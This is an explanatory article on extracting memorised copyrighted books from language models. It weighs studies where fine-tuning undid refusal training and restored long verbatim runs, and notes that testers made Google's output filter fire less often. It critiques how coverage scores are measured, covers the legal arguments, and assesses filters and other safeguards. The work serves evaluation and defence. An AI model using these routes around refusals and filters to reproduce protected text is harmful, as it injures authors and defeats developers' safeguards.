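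The synthetic control showed more extraction than the researchers first suggested. Liu and colleagues called the extraction "near-zero" in an earlier abstract but dropped that wording from the revised paper. Cooper (2026) points out in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that GPT-4o's coverage of Atwood's novel rose from 6.3% to 19.4% after training on the synthetic stories, although its longest run stayed at 18 words. Gemini reached 28.2%, with runs of up to 64 words, and DeepSeek reached 20.3%, with runs of up to 90 words.

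Learning the task therefore raises the score even without real novels. Real novels raise it further, possibly in part because they teach a model to write more like a novelist, which would produce more short matches by chance. That can't explain matches hundreds of words long.

### The same model before and after alignment

Llama 3.1 405B allows a more direct test of whether assistant training removes memorised text, because Meta published both the base model and the assistant version. The assistant version has been through alignment, which trains a model to follow instructions and decline some requests. Liu and colleagues tested both versions on the same books.

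| Version of Llama 3.1 405B | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Base model | Up to 92.0% |
| Meta's assistant version | 10.5–24.5% |
| Assistant version fine-tuned on Murakami | 49.7–80.3% |

The base model's longest copied run was 2,680 words. Alignment reduced coverage to near that of an ordinary assistant, and fine-tuning on unrelated novels restored most of it. The test books weren't in the fine-tuning data, so most of their wording must have remained in the weights after alignment. The same pattern held for two French novels, although the fine-tuning was entirely in English.

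This fits the ParaPO experiment, in which a model trained to avoid famous quotations produced them again when the system prompt changed. The fine-tuned Llama's scores didn't fully return to the base model's. Alignment may have erased some of the text, or fine-tuning may have failed to bring all of it back, and the experiment can't show which.

### How much of a book "85–90%" represents

Cooper, who also worked on the study of the four commercial models, considers the high coverage figures invalid. The usual standard for extraction is a match of about 37 words, not five. In 24 of the 243 results, Liu and colleagues reported coverage of 20–51% although no answer shared more than 20 consecutive words with the passage it was meant to recreate.

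The prompts make the problem worse. Each summary was about half the length of the original passage and gave its events in order, with the characters' names. Suppose a summary of the bridge story includes "a maintenance crew discovered a crack". A model that had never seen the story might expand this to "after a maintenance crew found a crack", which matches seven consecutive words of the original. The rule against counting phrases from the summary wouldn't exclude this match, because it removes only runs of five or more words.

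The revised paper adds some checks. The scores after fine-tuning are well above the 11.1% baseline for unrelated books, but that baseline doesn't measure how much a summary of the right book reveals. The researchers also found almost no correlation between how closely a summary followed its passage and how much the models copied. Because they measured copying by the longest copied run, this result is reassuring about long matches but provides little evidence about short ones. A better control would be to apply the whole procedure to books published after the models were trained.

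Cooper also objects that the paper doesn't report what the experiments cost. A conservative estimate is $11,500 for GPT-4o's answers alone, or about $140 per book, plus roughly $300 for fine-tuning. A reader who paid this would get scattered fragments, and would need a copy of the book to write the summaries and put the fragments in order. The argument that readers could use extraction instead of buying the book is therefore weak.

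Cooper accepts that the long runs are genuine and thinks it very plausible that fine-tuning could reveal a lot of undiscovered memorisation. In 2024, Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr had already fine-tuned ChatGPT and recovered pieces of *New York Times* articles, using the 50-token standard. The long runs are enough to show that fine-tuning defeats refusals, but the 85–90% figure is not a reliable estimate of how much of a book a customer can obtain. Anyone who cites it should also give the share covered by long runs.

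The distinction also matters in litigation. Cooper published the critique partly because current and prospective plaintiffs had asked about using the paper as evidence. Authors Alliance's *On Memorization* (2026) lists the paper among attempts to supply the evidence of market harm that the judge in *Kadrey v. Meta* found lacking.

### Whether extraction shows copying

Even a perfectly measured extraction may not prove what a plaintiff needs to prove. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* objects that testers bring their own knowledge. A PDF reader can open any file without knowing what is in it, but an extraction test usually starts with text from the book or knowledge of the training data, and involves repeated attempts by someone who knows what to look for. The paper compares this with using special techniques to recover a deleted file from a hard drive. The information is there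 in some sense, but that doesn't mean the drive holds a copy in the legal sense.

A second objection is that American courts have sometimes held the person who chooses to make a copy responsible for it, rather than the company whose machine carries out the command. On this view, evidence about copyright should come from a model's outputs. A tester should ask whether an output is substantially similar to protected expression, whether the similarity is literal, whether it persists across prompts, and whether the model would have produced similar text without access to the original.

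In *The Files are in the Computer*, by contrast, Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model memorises a text during training and that an adversarial user only reveals this. They also reject the comparison with a video recorder, which copies whatever its owner selects, because a model is much better at producing some works than others. The developer's choices during training affect which works it produces well.

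The matched comparison that Cooper and colleagues propose can test the objection about prior knowledge. If the procedure succeeds because of what the tester knows, it should also succeed on text the model has never seen. Ahmed and colleagues tried their procedure on a novel published in July 2025, after the training of all four models, and it failed at the first step. One novel is a small control, but the main result barely depends on it, because a sentence or two from the tester can't account for Claude producing nearly all of the about 77,000 words in the first *Harry Potter* book. The objection is much stronger against five-word matches obtained with detailed summaries.

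The control can't settle who is legally responsible. Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to take a practical approach and find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract. By that standard, the case that a model contains a copy is stronger for a book that Gemini continued on request than for one that took thousands of attempts with GPT-4.1. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), Sag argues that courts should use a model's outputs under realistic conditions to judge whether its training is transformative, which would favour fair use. Liu and colleagues argue that a developer's easily defeated safeguards should count against fair use, even when the purpose of the training is transformative.

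Developers can test for extraction before the legal question is settled. Tests with plain requests show what most users could get, while tests with jailbreaks or fine-tuning show how much the system relies on its safeguards to prevent extraction. Developers should report the two sets of results separately.

### What a tester should record

A score such as 76.8% means little without details of how the tester obtained it. A useful record would include the following.

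| Record | Reason |
|---|---|
| Model version, date, and whether the test used an app or the programmers' interface | Companies change their systems, and different products have different safeguards |
| All text from the work, or about it, that the tester supplied | A summary or a long excerpt can give away some of the wording |
| Every attempt, including failures, and the total cost | One success in 5,000 attempts is a different risk from success on the first |
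| Any fine-tuning data | The fine-tuned model is no longer the one that ordinary users see |
| What ended each run | A server error or a spending limit doesn't show that a safeguard worked |
| Longest copied run and total words in long runs, plus copied events and characters in fiction | Short matches inflate a score, and wording alone misses non-literal copying |
| Results of the same procedure on text the model has never seen | This shows how much of the score comes from predictability or from the prompt |

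The record should also include books from which no text was extracted, since listing only successes would exaggerate how much every model has memorized. Refused requests are worth repeating on another day, given how GPT-4.1 behaved.

A tester with little money can use an open model to choose which books to try. The three fine-tuned models in Liu and colleagues' study copied largely the same parts of the same books, and their scores for individual books correlated at 0.90 or higher. A company testing its own product can also switch off one safeguard at a time. If the product reproduces a book's text only when the output filter is off, the company knows that only the filter was blocking it.

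### Safeguards that still work after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can undo refusal tuning, and the customer can usually replace the system prompt. ParaPO and unlearning probably offer little protection either, because they often leave the wording in the weights. All these methods depend on the model's behavior, which fine-tuning is designed to change.

An output filter runs outside the model, so a customer can't remove it by fine-tuning. Google's filter still blocked output from the fine-tuned Gemini on at least ten of the test books, which lowered some of its scores. But it also let a lot of text through. Yuval Noah Harari's *Sapiens* triggered the filter, yet Gemini still produced runs of more than 50 words that together covered 41.6% of the book. Ahmed and colleagues also encountered the filter with the standard Gemini, and could make it act less often by changing how they used the model.

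A filter with a guaranteed limit, such as BloomScrub with abstention, should do better. Its 50-character limit would have blocked every long run in these studies if the books were on the blocklist. It wouldn't have blocked most runs of five or six words, and a customer who collects a hundred answers per passage could accumulate many of those.

Anchored Decoding could also still work if the company applied it to the fine-tuned model and kept the licensed model unchanged. But the licensed model has learned neither *Harry Potter* nor the customer's preferred style, so a strict limit would also suppress some of the style the customer paid for.

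The company that hosts the model can also run a standard set of copying tests on each fine-tuned version before the customer may use it, and watch for unusual volumes of output. By Cooper's estimate, the GPT-4o experiments generated the equivalent of 8,100 books, which should be easy to notice. Neither measure would reliably catch a single copied paragraph sent to a novelist.

These outside safeguards don't help with open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the model can leave them out. For these models, the developer's best option is to limit memorisation through deduplication and methods such as goldfish loss.
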